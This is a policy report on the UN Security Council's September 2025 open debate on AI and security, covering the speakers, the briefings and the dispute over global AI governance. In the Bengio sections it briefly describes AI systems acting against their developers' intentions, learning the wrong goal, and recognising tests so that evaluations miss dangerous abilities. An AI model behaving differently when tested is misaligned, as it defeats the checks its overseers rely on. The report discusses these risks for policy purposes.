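# The UN Security Council's Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence, September 2025

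## How Korea organised the debate and who took part

In September 2025 the UN Security Council held an open debate in New York on artificial intelligence (AI) and international peace and security. Lee Jae Myung, President of the Republic of Korea (South Korea), chaired the first sitting on 24 September. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford University, briefed the Council. More than 70 governments spoke over three days. Most speakers thought AI could both help prevent wars and make them worse. They disagreed about whether the Security Council was the right place to act and whether states should govern AI through international bodies, an idea the United States rejected outright.

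### The Council's powers and its meetings

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, the Council has "primary responsibility" for maintaining international peace and security. It may investigate disputes and recommend ways to settle them. If it determines that there is a threat to the peace, it may also impose sanctions or authorise the use of force, and every UN member must carry out its decisions. The General Assembly can only make recommendations on these subjects.

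The Council takes its most important decisions by resolution. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. On 18 September, six days before the AI debate, the United States vetoed a draft resolution on a Gaza ceasefire that the other fourteen members supported, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution on Gaza Ceasefire* (2025). The Council can also issue a presidential statement, which the president reads out on behalf of all the members. The members don't vote on the statement, but all fifteen must agree to its wording, so any member, elected or permanent, can block it. Such statements carry political weight but do not normally bind anyone.

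At a briefing, UN officials or outside experts report to the Council, and then only its members make statements. At an open debate, any other UN member may also ask to speak under rule 37 of the Council's rules of procedure, though it has no vote. Rule 39 covers experts and organisations. Most Council meetings end without a resolution or a presidential statement, but an open debate can produce either. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 2025* (2025) lists a unanimous resolution for the open debate of 22 July and a presidential statement for that of 24 October, but nothing for the one on AI.

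The presidency of the Council rotates monthly among its members in English alphabetical order. The president chairs meetings, proposes the month's programme and, by custom, chooses one or two subjects for "signature events". The president has no special power to get a text adopted. Korea sat on the Council in 2024 and 2025 and held the presidency twice, in June 2024 and September 2025. Its first signature event was on cyber security, and El Salvador's speaker later described the AI debate as the next step after it.

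### Earlier meetings on AI

The Council had already met twice on AI. The United Kingdom called the first meeting in July 2023, during its presidency. Guterres briefed the members alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Security Council Report's entry for the official record, *S/PV.9381*, describes the meeting as a "high-level briefing". The United States held the second in December 2024, where Guterres briefed again, as did Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. A United Nations transcript of that meeting also lists Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, among the invited speakers.

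Council members had also discussed AI in "Arria-formula" meetings, informal gatherings that one or more members host. They are named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in 1992. They are not meetings of the Council and cannot adopt anything. The hosts decide whom to invite and often let states outside the Council speak. Greece, France and Korea organised one on AI in April 2025, and the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, told the Council in September that the open debate built on it.

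Korea's ambassador to the UN, Jihoon Cha (2025), in *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, counted two "open briefings" on AI since 2023 and proposed "the first Security Council open debate" on how AI innovation could promote peace. That description is accurate for formal meetings. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, also counts only the British and American meetings before it, and the wider UN membership does not speak at briefings. Governments outside the Council could already discuss AI at Arria-formula meetings that the hosts had opened to them, or raise it in open debates on related subjects such as cyber security. In September 2025 they could, for the first time, ask to speak at a formal Council meeting about AI itself.

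### What Korea wanted from the debate

With his letter Cha enclosed a concept note, the paper in which a Council president explains the purpose of a debate. Korea had three aims:

- to get governments to discuss how they could together make the most of AI's benefits for peace and security and keep its risks down;
- to have them describe their own approaches to developing and using AI responsibly, including in their armed forces;
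- to consider what role the Security Council might have.

Korea worded the third aim cautiously ("consider the potential role") and did not propose a resolution or a statement for adoption. Security Council Report noted the day before the debate that some members doubted the Council should take up the subject at all. The note's guiding questions were more direct. Three of the four were about what the Council itself could do: how it could help ensure that peace operations and peace processes used AI lawfully, which of its tools suited the most urgent kinds of misuse, and how it could strengthen work already under way elsewhere. Korea also suggested that the Council could draw attention to risks outside the mandates of other UN bodies.

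Cha gave the speed of change as the reason for the debate's timing. He pointed to the rapid spread of generative AI models, which produce text, images and other content; "decision-support" systems, which advise commanders; and weapons that use AI. He called AI "the ultimate dual-use technology", meaning that the same systems serve civilian and military ends. The same tools could monitor the spread of weapons of mass destruction or help someone design them.

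Korea had also helped organise earlier summits on AI. In 2023 it and the Netherlands began a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), with the first summit in The Hague. Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, where many of the governments present endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding set of principles for military AI. In May 2024 Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, which dealt mainly with civilian AI and produced a declaration on safety, innovation and inclusion.

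Korea and the Netherlands then took the issue of military AI to the UN. They drafted General Assembly resolution 79/239, which the Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. In it, states affirmed that military uses of AI are fully subject to international law, including the UN Charter, human rights law and international humanitarian law (the rules that limit how wars are fought). Lee described it as the first General Assembly resolution on the subject. In a follow-up report published a few weeks before the debate, Guterres recommended that states begin a dedicated process on military AI.

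All of this work was voluntary. Governments could choose whether to endorse the summit texts, and a General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation. Only the Security Council, among the forums on Korea's list, could have imposed obligations, and Korea did not ask it to impose any.

### Lee's statement

Lee spoke for his own country after the three briefers. He began by citing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about its dangers and has compared today's AI to a very cute tiger cub. According to the United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Lee said the cub might grow into "a predator that devours us" or might become a well-loved companion like Derpy, the tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*.

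Much of what followed was about inequality between countries. Lee thought AI could help with slow growth and high prices, and with health, food and education. But he warned that countries that failed to prepare for it might end up behind a "silicon curtain", a technological divide worse than the Iron Curtain that split Europe in the Cold War. Lee didn't accuse anyone of creating this divide, but Maxim Ryzhenkov, the foreign minister of Belarus, used the same image the next day to accuse the West of drawing the curtain on purpose, to keep the rest of the world out of AI and gain a military advantage.

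Lee did not believe that governments could stop or reverse the technology, and he compared any attempt to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He said the "only viable and wise choice" was to compete for national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind. This formula is appealing but hard to apply. Lee also warned that an AI arms race, which is itself a competition for national interest, could make the world less stable, but he did not say where competition should stop.

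Lee's message about the Council was similar to the concept note's. He said AI could help to monitor weapons of mass destruction and speed up humanitarian aid, but outside human control it could bring a surge of disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks. He said the Council had responded to new threats before, from terrorism to pandemics, and should now reassess the security landscape and "seek new collective responses". He left it to the other members to say what those responses might be.

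Lee's most specific commitment concerned the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies that includes China, Russia and the United States. Korea was chairing APEC that year, and Lee said it was working to have the group adopt an "APEC AI Initiative". APEC's leaders did so at their summit in Gyeongju, Korea, on 1 November 2025. The initiative is voluntary, runs from 2026 to 2030 and covers economic growth, skills and investment in AI infrastructure, but not military AI. Still, Korea had got China and the United States to accept a common text on AI five weeks after they argued opposite positions on global governance in the Security Council.

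### Three sittings

The debate ran for about seven hours. Korea had asked speakers to keep to three minutes and to make joint statements where they could, but so many governments signed up that the Council had to resume the meeting twice.

| Sitting | Date (2025) | Length | States that spoke | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 September | 3 h 3 min | at least 22 | Guterres, Bengio, Choi |
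| Second | 25 September | 3 h 7 min | 39 | European Council, Holy See, Red Cross |
| Third | 26 September | 50 min | 10 | INTERPOL |

UN pages disagree about the date of the last sitting. The video page for that sitting, the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), is labelled 25 September, but the table of the year's meetings gives 26 September. The later date is almost certainly right, because the first speaker at that sitting, Türkiye's deputy foreign minister Levent Gümrükçü, said the debate was "on its third day now", according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*.

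The timing helped attendance because presidents and ministers were already in New York for the General Assembly's annual high-level week. Among the Council's ten elected members, Korea, Slovenia and Somalia were represented by their presidents and Greece by its prime minister. Algeria, Guyana, Panama and Sierra Leone sent their foreign ministers, and Pakistan sent its defence minister. Denmark was the only elected member not represented by a leader or minister.

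The permanent members sent less senior people. The highest-ranking was David Lammy, the United Kingdom's deputy prime minister. China sent Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice-minister of foreign affairs, and the United States sent Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In its press summary of the first sitting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, the United Nations gives ministers' names and titles but identifies the speakers for France and Russia only as "delegate" and "representative".

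First-day speakers from countries outside the Council included the presidents of Kyrgyzstan, Poland and Portugal, the prime ministers of Fiji and the Netherlands, and a vice-president of Yemen. Liechtenstein closed the sitting.

Most speakers on the second day were foreign ministers. The United Nations' speakers' list, *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), includes 24, among them the ministers of Australia, Indonesia, Singapore, Spain and Ukraine. Qatar sent a minister of state and the Democratic Republic of the Congo its minister for higher education. The other thirteen states, including Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and Mexico, sent deputy ministers or senior officials. Iceland's minister spoke for all five Nordic countries, so Finland, Norway and Sweden did not speak separately. António Costa, President of the European Council, spoke first, and the chief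 legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross spoke last.

The ministers had finished speaking by the third day. Türkiye and Saudi Arabia sent deputy ministers. Brazil, Canada, El Salvador, Israel, Malaysia, Malta, Nepal and Thailand spoke through representatives whom the UN's list does not name. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, spoke next. Pakistan then spoke a second time to answer accusations from a delegation it did not identify, and the president adjourned the meeting.

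## What Guterres, Bengio and Choi told the Council

Guterres, Secretary-General since 2017, spoke first, and Bengio followed by video link. Besides his post in Montréal, Bengio is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, according to Security Council Report. He launched the non-profit to work on safer AI. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Choi, who grew up in South Korea, is a professor of computer science and a senior fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

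### Guterres's four priorities

Guterres said AI could help governments predict hunger and displacement, clear landmines and spot violence before it broke out. But he warned that recent wars had become testing grounds for AI that picks targets, that AI-enabled cyberattacks could cripple essential services within minutes, and that a fabricated recording could set off a diplomatic crisis. He added that large AI models' demand for energy, water and scarce minerals was creating new tensions.

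Guterres's first priority was human control over the use of force. Lethal autonomous weapons systems select and attack targets without human intervention. He repeated his call for a ban on those that operate outside human control, and he wanted states to conclude a binding treaty in 2026. He also said that as long as nuclear weapons existed, humans and not machines had to decide on their use.

A ban like this depends on what counts as control. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a computer's suggested target is formally in charge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. The report is about AI in general, but a commander in battle has less time to check than most people. Guterres asked for human judgement as well as human control, which partly addresses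 the problem, but he did not say how anyone would test for that judgement.

He also wanted coherent international regulation. Governments would review the legality of military AI, hold people accountable for its use and keep it from making prohibited weapons easier to obtain. He asked governments, technology platforms, the media and civil society to protect information during conflicts by detecting AI-generated deception and tracing it quickly to its source. Finally, he wanted all countries to have the skills, data and computing power to shape AI themselves. None of the four priorities dealt directly with energy, water or minerals.

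Guterres argued that governments could agree on rules and build institutions for AI because they had done so for nuclear arms and aviation safety. Every government wants planes to land safely, but military AI is closer to nuclear arms, where rivals wanted ways to check on each other before they accepted limits. Guterres did not explain how rivals could do this with software. Bengio took up the problem in the next briefing.

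### How soon, and how safe

According to the machine-made United Nations transcript, Bengio began by saying that if past trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "in as little as five years, maybe 10". That would be between 2030 and 2035. The United Nations press summary left out the condition that past trends continue. He added that nobody could know how fast AI would progress, and that progress might speed up as companies used AI to do AI research.

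In February 2026 Bengio and his co-authors on the safety report still thought a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration were all plausible before 2030. By November there was evidence of acceleration at one leading company, Anthropic. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the likely cause was heavy use of AI in the company's research. The Ledger, a website that tracks predictions about AI, links the finding to forecasts of a superhuman AI programmer in 2027 and of "weakly general" AI in 2028. Both milestones are narrower than the one Bengio described, but the evidence favours the early end of his range.

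Bengio's more serious point was that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people". The 2026 safety report largely supports him. Bengio and colleagues describe alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, as an open scientific problem, and say it is unclear whether current methods will be enough for more capable systems. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. But Bengio and colleagues judge that existing systems cannot yet escape human control, and that there is too little evidence to say whether future ones will.

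Bengio chaired the report, so it is not an independent check on his claims, although more than 30 people wrote it and experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed it. Its evidence also stops at December 2025. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the report's launch, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a new UN body co-chaired by Bengio, warned in its *Preliminary Report* that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities.

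### The study of hallucinations

Bengio oversimplified one piece of evidence. He told the Council that OpenAI had just concluded that hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that AI models produce, were "unavoidable with currently known designs". He was almost certainly referring to a study by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models". A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to make it useful and accurate.

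Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on a base model's errors by comparing producing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A base model can be used for judging by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's rate of producing errors is at least twice its rate of misjudging statements, apart from some correction terms that are usually small. Judging is very hard when facts follow no pattern, as with the birthdays of obscure people. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of such facts wrong.

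One of the correction terms measures the model's miscalibration, which is roughly how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. The usual first stage of training keeps this term small, so the limit applies. Further training can change the model's behaviour, and a model can avoid an error by answering "I don't know".

The way developers score their models gives them little reason to encourage this answer. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a guess could only help the score. They proposed deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

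OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), lists the idea that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception. It also compares two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, almost always answered and got 75% of the questions wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong. The two models answered nearly the same share correctly, 24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

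Others read the study as Bengio did, including The Decoder, which ran the headline *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the study, co-author Vempala (2025) separated the errors that the first stage of training makes unavoidable from those that better scoring could remove. Bengio's wider argument still holds after this correction, and the study even supports it. Developers wanted truthful models, but their tests rewarded confident guessing, which is a small example of how training can teach a system something other than what people want.

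### Bengio's three risks

Bengio presented three risks from the safety report's first edition, published in January 2025. The risks differ in who directs the AI and whether it follows instructions.

- **Concentration of power.** A few companies, countries or individuals could use very capable AI to gain a disproportionate economic, political or military advantage. The technology would be working exactly as its owners wished.
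- **Malicious use.** AI could make it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems or spread disinformation. Here too the AI obeys, but the person using it wants to do harm.
- **Misalignment.** An AI system could act against the intentions of the people who built or used it. In the extreme case, which Bengio called loss of control, it would operate outside anyone's control and people could not reverse this.

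Bengio and colleagues explain two ways misalignment can arise. Developers may give a system a goal that only approximates what they want, as with the tests that rewarded guessing. Or the system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

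Solving misalignment would not remove the other two dangers. A perfectly obedient system would be more useful to a terrorist or would-be dictator than an unreliable one, so Bengio asked for political measures as well as research.

He argued that governments should plan for loss-of-control scenarios "even if their probability is small", because they would put all of humanity at risk. Later in the sitting, the United States dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as a danger to progress.

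### Research, verification and red lines

Bengio asked for much more research on safe AI and gave LawZero's "Scientist AI" as an example. He wants to build a system that is safe by design and can check whether other AI systems are following instructions. Bengio and colleagues describe similar research on a system that makes predictions but does not pursue goals of its own, and that could provide extra oversight of less trustworthy systems.

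He also called for technology to verify international agreements, so that countries that do not trust each other can check that the others are keeping their promises, as they do with nuclear weapons. He said work was under way on both software and hardware, and pointed the Council to a brief by the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board.

AI is harder to inspect than missiles are, because anyone with access to a model's files can copy them and the same chips can serve a hospital or an army. One idea is for AI chips to record how heavily their owners use them. A country could then show, without handing over any model, that it had not trained one above an agreed size. Software might also let inspectors confirm which model a company was running and how it had performed in tests. But if models can recognise when they are being tested, a good result is weak evidence that a country is complying.

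Bengio wanted governments to have "substantial visibility and control" over decisions that companies now make in private. He also supported international "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states would agree to prohibit. He was a signatory of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners had launched during the General Assembly two days before the debate. The campaigners wanted governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 and enforce it, and they cited earlier agreements on biological weapons and human cloning.

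*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the launch announcement for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, reported that more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the call. They included ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The announcement listed dangers such as engineered pandemics and loss of human control, but it did not specify exactly what governments should prohibit. Such a broad appeal can attract people who disagree about the details. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he had signed although he could not "fully endorse the word 'soon'".

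### Choi's case for wider access

Choi was concerned with the people who have no part in building AI. Developers had put most of their money and effort into "scaling", which means using ever more data and computing power. In *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All*, the written text of her briefing, Choi (2025) called the results impressive but objected that scaling left the most advanced models to "a mere handful of companies in just a few countries". She thought this also hurt science, because researchers elsewhere could not test ideas that might lead to the next breakthrough.

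Evidence from 2026 supports Choi's point about concentration. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026) reported that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems. Use is also uneven. The safety report estimates adoption at over 50% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and under 10% in many lower-income economies, though these estimates rely largely on data from Windows users.

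Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, narrow the gap. A university can build on one without paying for the original training, and Bengio and colleagues found that these models particularly help people with few resources. But running a large one still requires expensive equipment. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, has about 600 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), far too many for an ordinary computer.

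Choi therefore wanted smaller models that could learn from much less data, adapt through interaction and recognise what they did not know. She pointed out that children gain common sense by observing the world, not by reading endless words. She presented such models as research for governments to fund and did not suggest that anyone already knew how to build them. Bengio and colleagues found that by early 2026 progress depended less on making models bigger and more on later stages of training and on using extra computing power each time a model worked on an answer. This shift only partly serves Choi's aim, because a model of modest size can still be expensive to use.

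She also wanted AI to serve more languages and cultures. She said leading models worked less well in many languages other than English and reflected narrow cultural assumptions. To fix this, she said, developers would have to rethink the training data, what they trained models to do and how they tested them, because patching gaps afterwards would not work. Bengio and colleagues confirm that models do worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

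Small size and wide coverage can conflict. OpenAI gives the example of a question asked in Māori. A small model with no Māori can simply say so, which leaves the speaker without an answer, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

Choi asked governments and international bodies to pay for risky research that companies tend to avoid. She also wanted public datasets in many languages, better tests of cultural range, and shared computing power for universities and countries that could not afford their own. She said fellowships and training would help more people use these resources. Much of this matched Guterres's fourth priority.

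### Would wider access reduce Bengio's risks?

Bengio and Choi agreed that too few companies and countries held the most capable AI systems, and Bengio also wanted the benefits shared globally. But Bengio said little about who could build AI, and Choi did not discuss weapons or misuse. Giving more people access would have a different effect on each of the risks Bengio raised.

It would reduce the concentration of power most if countries could build and run AI themselves. A government that only rents a foreign company's model gains a useful tool but comes to depend on that company. More efficient methods also might not help smaller developers catch up, because the largest companies could use the same methods with far more computing power.

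Malicious use would probably get worse if wider access meant publishing very capable models. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring them, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Several companies added such safeguards to new models in 2025 when they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Small models would be no safer if they became as capable as Choi hopes. Most of her specific proposals carry less risk. A fellowship or a collection of texts in a neglected language would be of little use to a terrorist, and the operators of a shared public computer could check what people were doing with it.

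The effect on misalignment is harder to predict. More researchers could study the models and find faults that a few companies had missed, and a system that recognised the limits of its knowledge would be safer. But with more developers, it is more likely that one of them would be careless, and competition may lead them to spend less on safeguards. The danger also depends on what people connect a system to and what they authorise it to do. An unreliable model that answers homework questions can do far less damage than one that controls a power grid. Governments could restrict AI in critical systems while widening access elsewhere, though they would give up some of its benefits.

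## Whether AI should be governed internationally

Each government could restrict AI alone, or governments could do it together. The members of the Security Council disagreed about which was better, partly because speakers used the phrase "global governance" for three different things:

- an international body with power to bind states or developers, for example by licensing AI models or ordering a company to stop training one;
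- rules that states agree on together and then apply themselves, whether in a treaty or in voluntary standards;
- a forum where scientists report what they know and governments discuss it.

The United States opposed a world regulator for AI, which it called "centralized control", but none of the other fourteen members had proposed one. Mitsotakis came closest when he urged the Council to "govern the age of AI". Most members wanted shared rules of some kind. Six of them, including China, France and Russia, also welcomed two UN forums on AI that the General Assembly had set up a month earlier. A government could support these forums and still oppose a world regulator.

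### The American argument

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke directly after China's vice-minister. His argument had four premises:

1. AI will bring higher productivity, more capable individuals and scientific discoveries if it spreads widely and responsibly.
2. Broad regulation slows innovation and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest".
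3. Preoccupation with social equity, climate catastrophe and existential risk holds back progress.
4. Free citizens, prudent statesmen and independent nations should steer AI, not bureaucracies.

He concluded that his government would, in the wording of the UN press summary, "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He acknowledged that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and strengthen systems of political control, but the safeguard he cited was American law, with its protections for privacy and civil liberties.

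Kratsios made a fuller case at a summit in New Delhi five months later. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary to earn the public's trust, but wanted each country to write its own, sector by sector. He cited nuclear power as a technology that he thought fear had held back for decades, whereas Guterres had cited nuclear arms control as a reason to support international rules.

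The second premise is the most interesting, because Bengio also feared concentrated power. Kratsios has a point about regulation. Compliance costs that Google could easily absorb could close a start-up, and a powerful state would be tempted to capture a world body that decided who could train advanced models. But rules can exempt small developers, and power can also become concentrated without a global regulator. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel found in 2026 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

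### Exports instead of global rules

Kratsios offered American technology to allies and trading partners, telling the Council they could use it to build "sovereign" AI systems of their own. President Trump had called for a programme to export "full-stack" packages, which combine the parts of a working AI system, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

In New Delhi he said sovereignty meant that countries should buy the best components now, run them within their borders and let local companies develop the rest, because no country could make every component itself. He announced new AI programmes at several US lending and development agencies to help poorer countries pay for the components. He also announced a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers, run through the Peace Corps, to help those countries use what they bought.

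The offer is more practical than many of the proposals for shared rules, since a declaration of principles does little for a health ministry that needs computers this year. It also suits the United States, because American companies would sell the equipment, and Kratsios presented the programme as part of making American AI the world's "gold standard". Owning a data centre does not guarantee access to the next model. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, wanted assurances about future access.

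The United States had taken a different position in December 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and his secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the Council's meeting. VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, a US government editorial, quotes Blinken on AI's promise for medicine and disaster prediction, but also on hackers and on repressive governments that use AI to track journalists. Speaking for the United Kingdom in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on AI.

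The Assembly had adopted that resolution by consensus in March 2024. It called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI but was not binding. The Biden administration had therefore led work on shared principles without setting up a world regulator. Under Trump, the United States changed its attitude to those principles and to the forums where governments discuss them.

### Power and access

Musa Timothy Kabba, the foreign minister of Sierra Leone, challenged the idea that AI would do good simply by spreading. He said Africa had suffered after every critical invention, citing the better ships that carried Africans into slavery and the guns that killed them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He wanted a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power" over everyone else.

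The history Kabba described shows that a technology can spread widely and still serve mainly the people who control it, though it does not prove that AI will follow the same course. Kratsios feared the power a global regulator might acquire, while Kabba was concerned with the power companies and governments already had.

Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha Vásquez, made a similar case about companies. He said private developers could not go on escaping public scrutiny and called the lack of regulation a "systemic risk". He wanted an international framework with transparency, equal access and independent audits of AI systems. He did not say who would carry out the audits or what would happen to a company that failed one. Panama would be asking for shared rules if national authorities did the audits, but Kratsios's objection would apply if an international inspectorate did them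 and had the power to punish companies.

Panama treated American technology and international rules as compatible. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, along with Costa Rica and El Salvador. Costa Rica had helped negotiate the new UN forums, and El Salvador was about to co-chair one of them.

Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, President of Somalia, warned of "digital colonialism, particularly in Africa", meaning that foreigners would control both the technology and the data that Africans produced, and that the communities most affected would depend on those foreigners. He called for clear global standards, African control of African data and more home-grown technology. Kratsios also talked about sovereignty, but he saw international bodies as the threat to it, while Mohamud was concerned about foreign suppliers. A full package of American AI might be an example of the problem Mohamud described.

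Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said internet coverage was 38% in Africa, compared with a world average above 68%. He said the continent had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its data storage and processing capacity, and that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the information technology regulations they needed.

These numbers partly support Kratsios's position, because a country without data centres needs investment. He said in New Delhi that developing countries were falling behind. But the last figure counts against his view that AI governance "must be local", because a government with few laws and few specialists is poorly placed to question a foreign company about its model. Common standards and shared testing could help it do so without giving any world body power over it. Attaf wanted help with infrastructure and regulation, and said Africa refused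 to be a "lab rat" for other people's technology.

Choi had made the scientific case for wider access earlier in the debate. The African ministers added the political argument that people who only use AI have little say in how others build it.

### China, France and the United Kingdom

China presented the most developed programme. Ma Zhaoxu wanted the UN to play "a central role" in global AI governance, with standards based on broad consensus. He promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy, and recalled China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. He also attacked the cutting of supply chains, "decoupling" and "high fences around a small yard". The last phrase refers to the American policy of strictly controlling a limited set of advanced technologies, including the chips that China needs for AI.

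This programme serves China's interests. An international norm against technology barriers would put pressure on Washington to sell those chips. Training courses would win China goodwill and perhaps customers. A system that runs on consensus would let China block any rule it disliked. Ma did not suggest that a UN body should inspect Chinese companies.

China also kept working on its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it plans to base in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. No Western countries and few African ones took part. Some participants in a forum that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments.

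France's representative called for a "common governance architecture" based on international law and human rights. He argued that if blocs of countries adopted different rules, they would compete over regulation and the digital divide would deepen. France was already applying the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on developers and users of high-risk systems. If the common rules were close to the EU's, European companies would avoid a disadvantage against less regulated competitors. The EU has since found its own rules hard to apply, and in 2026 it postponed the Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months.

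The United Kingdom asked for less. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, Lammy told the Council that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "on the horizon". He said the only way forward was resilience, which he described as learning to use AI tools and building them safely into society. He said the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, had more dedicated researchers than any other such body in the world. He noted that the secretariat of Bengio's safety report was in Britain.

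Lammy welcomed new safeguards for military AI but proposed neither a general AI treaty nor a new institution. His approach lets Britain use its expertise to gain influence without quarrelling with Washington. But a testing institute can find a dangerous fault in a model and still have no power over the foreign company that made it.

All these governments, like the United States, recommended arrangements that would help them. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but not to dismiss them. For example, countries with few computers are right that computing power is too concentrated, even though they would benefit from spreading it more widely.

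### What the Assembly created

The two forums on AI are a good test of the American objection because they already existed and had published rules. The General Assembly established both on 26 August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets out what each may do.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research and publish one summary report a year, along with shorter briefs on particular subjects. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may warn governments of a danger but may not tell them which law to pass.

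The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its subjects include safety, human rights, open-source software and the needs of poorer countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion.

The two forums are for science and discussion, and the resolution limits their work to "the non-military domain". Neither can license a model, inspect a company or punish a state, so they are not centralized control by the definition used here. UN staff support them within existing budgets, and voluntary donations pay for extras.

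The American objection is stronger as a worry about the future. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These would inform a wider UN review of digital policy. Common understandings are not laws, but governments sometimes turn them into standards and later treaties.

Some supporters hope for this kind of development. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues that scientific assessments of climate change and biodiversity led to collective action when they were both credible and politically legitimate. Kratsios, who regards climate policy as an excuse for bureaucracy, would find the comparison alarming. But governments would have to agree to each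 further step, and the United States could refuse to join a treaty.

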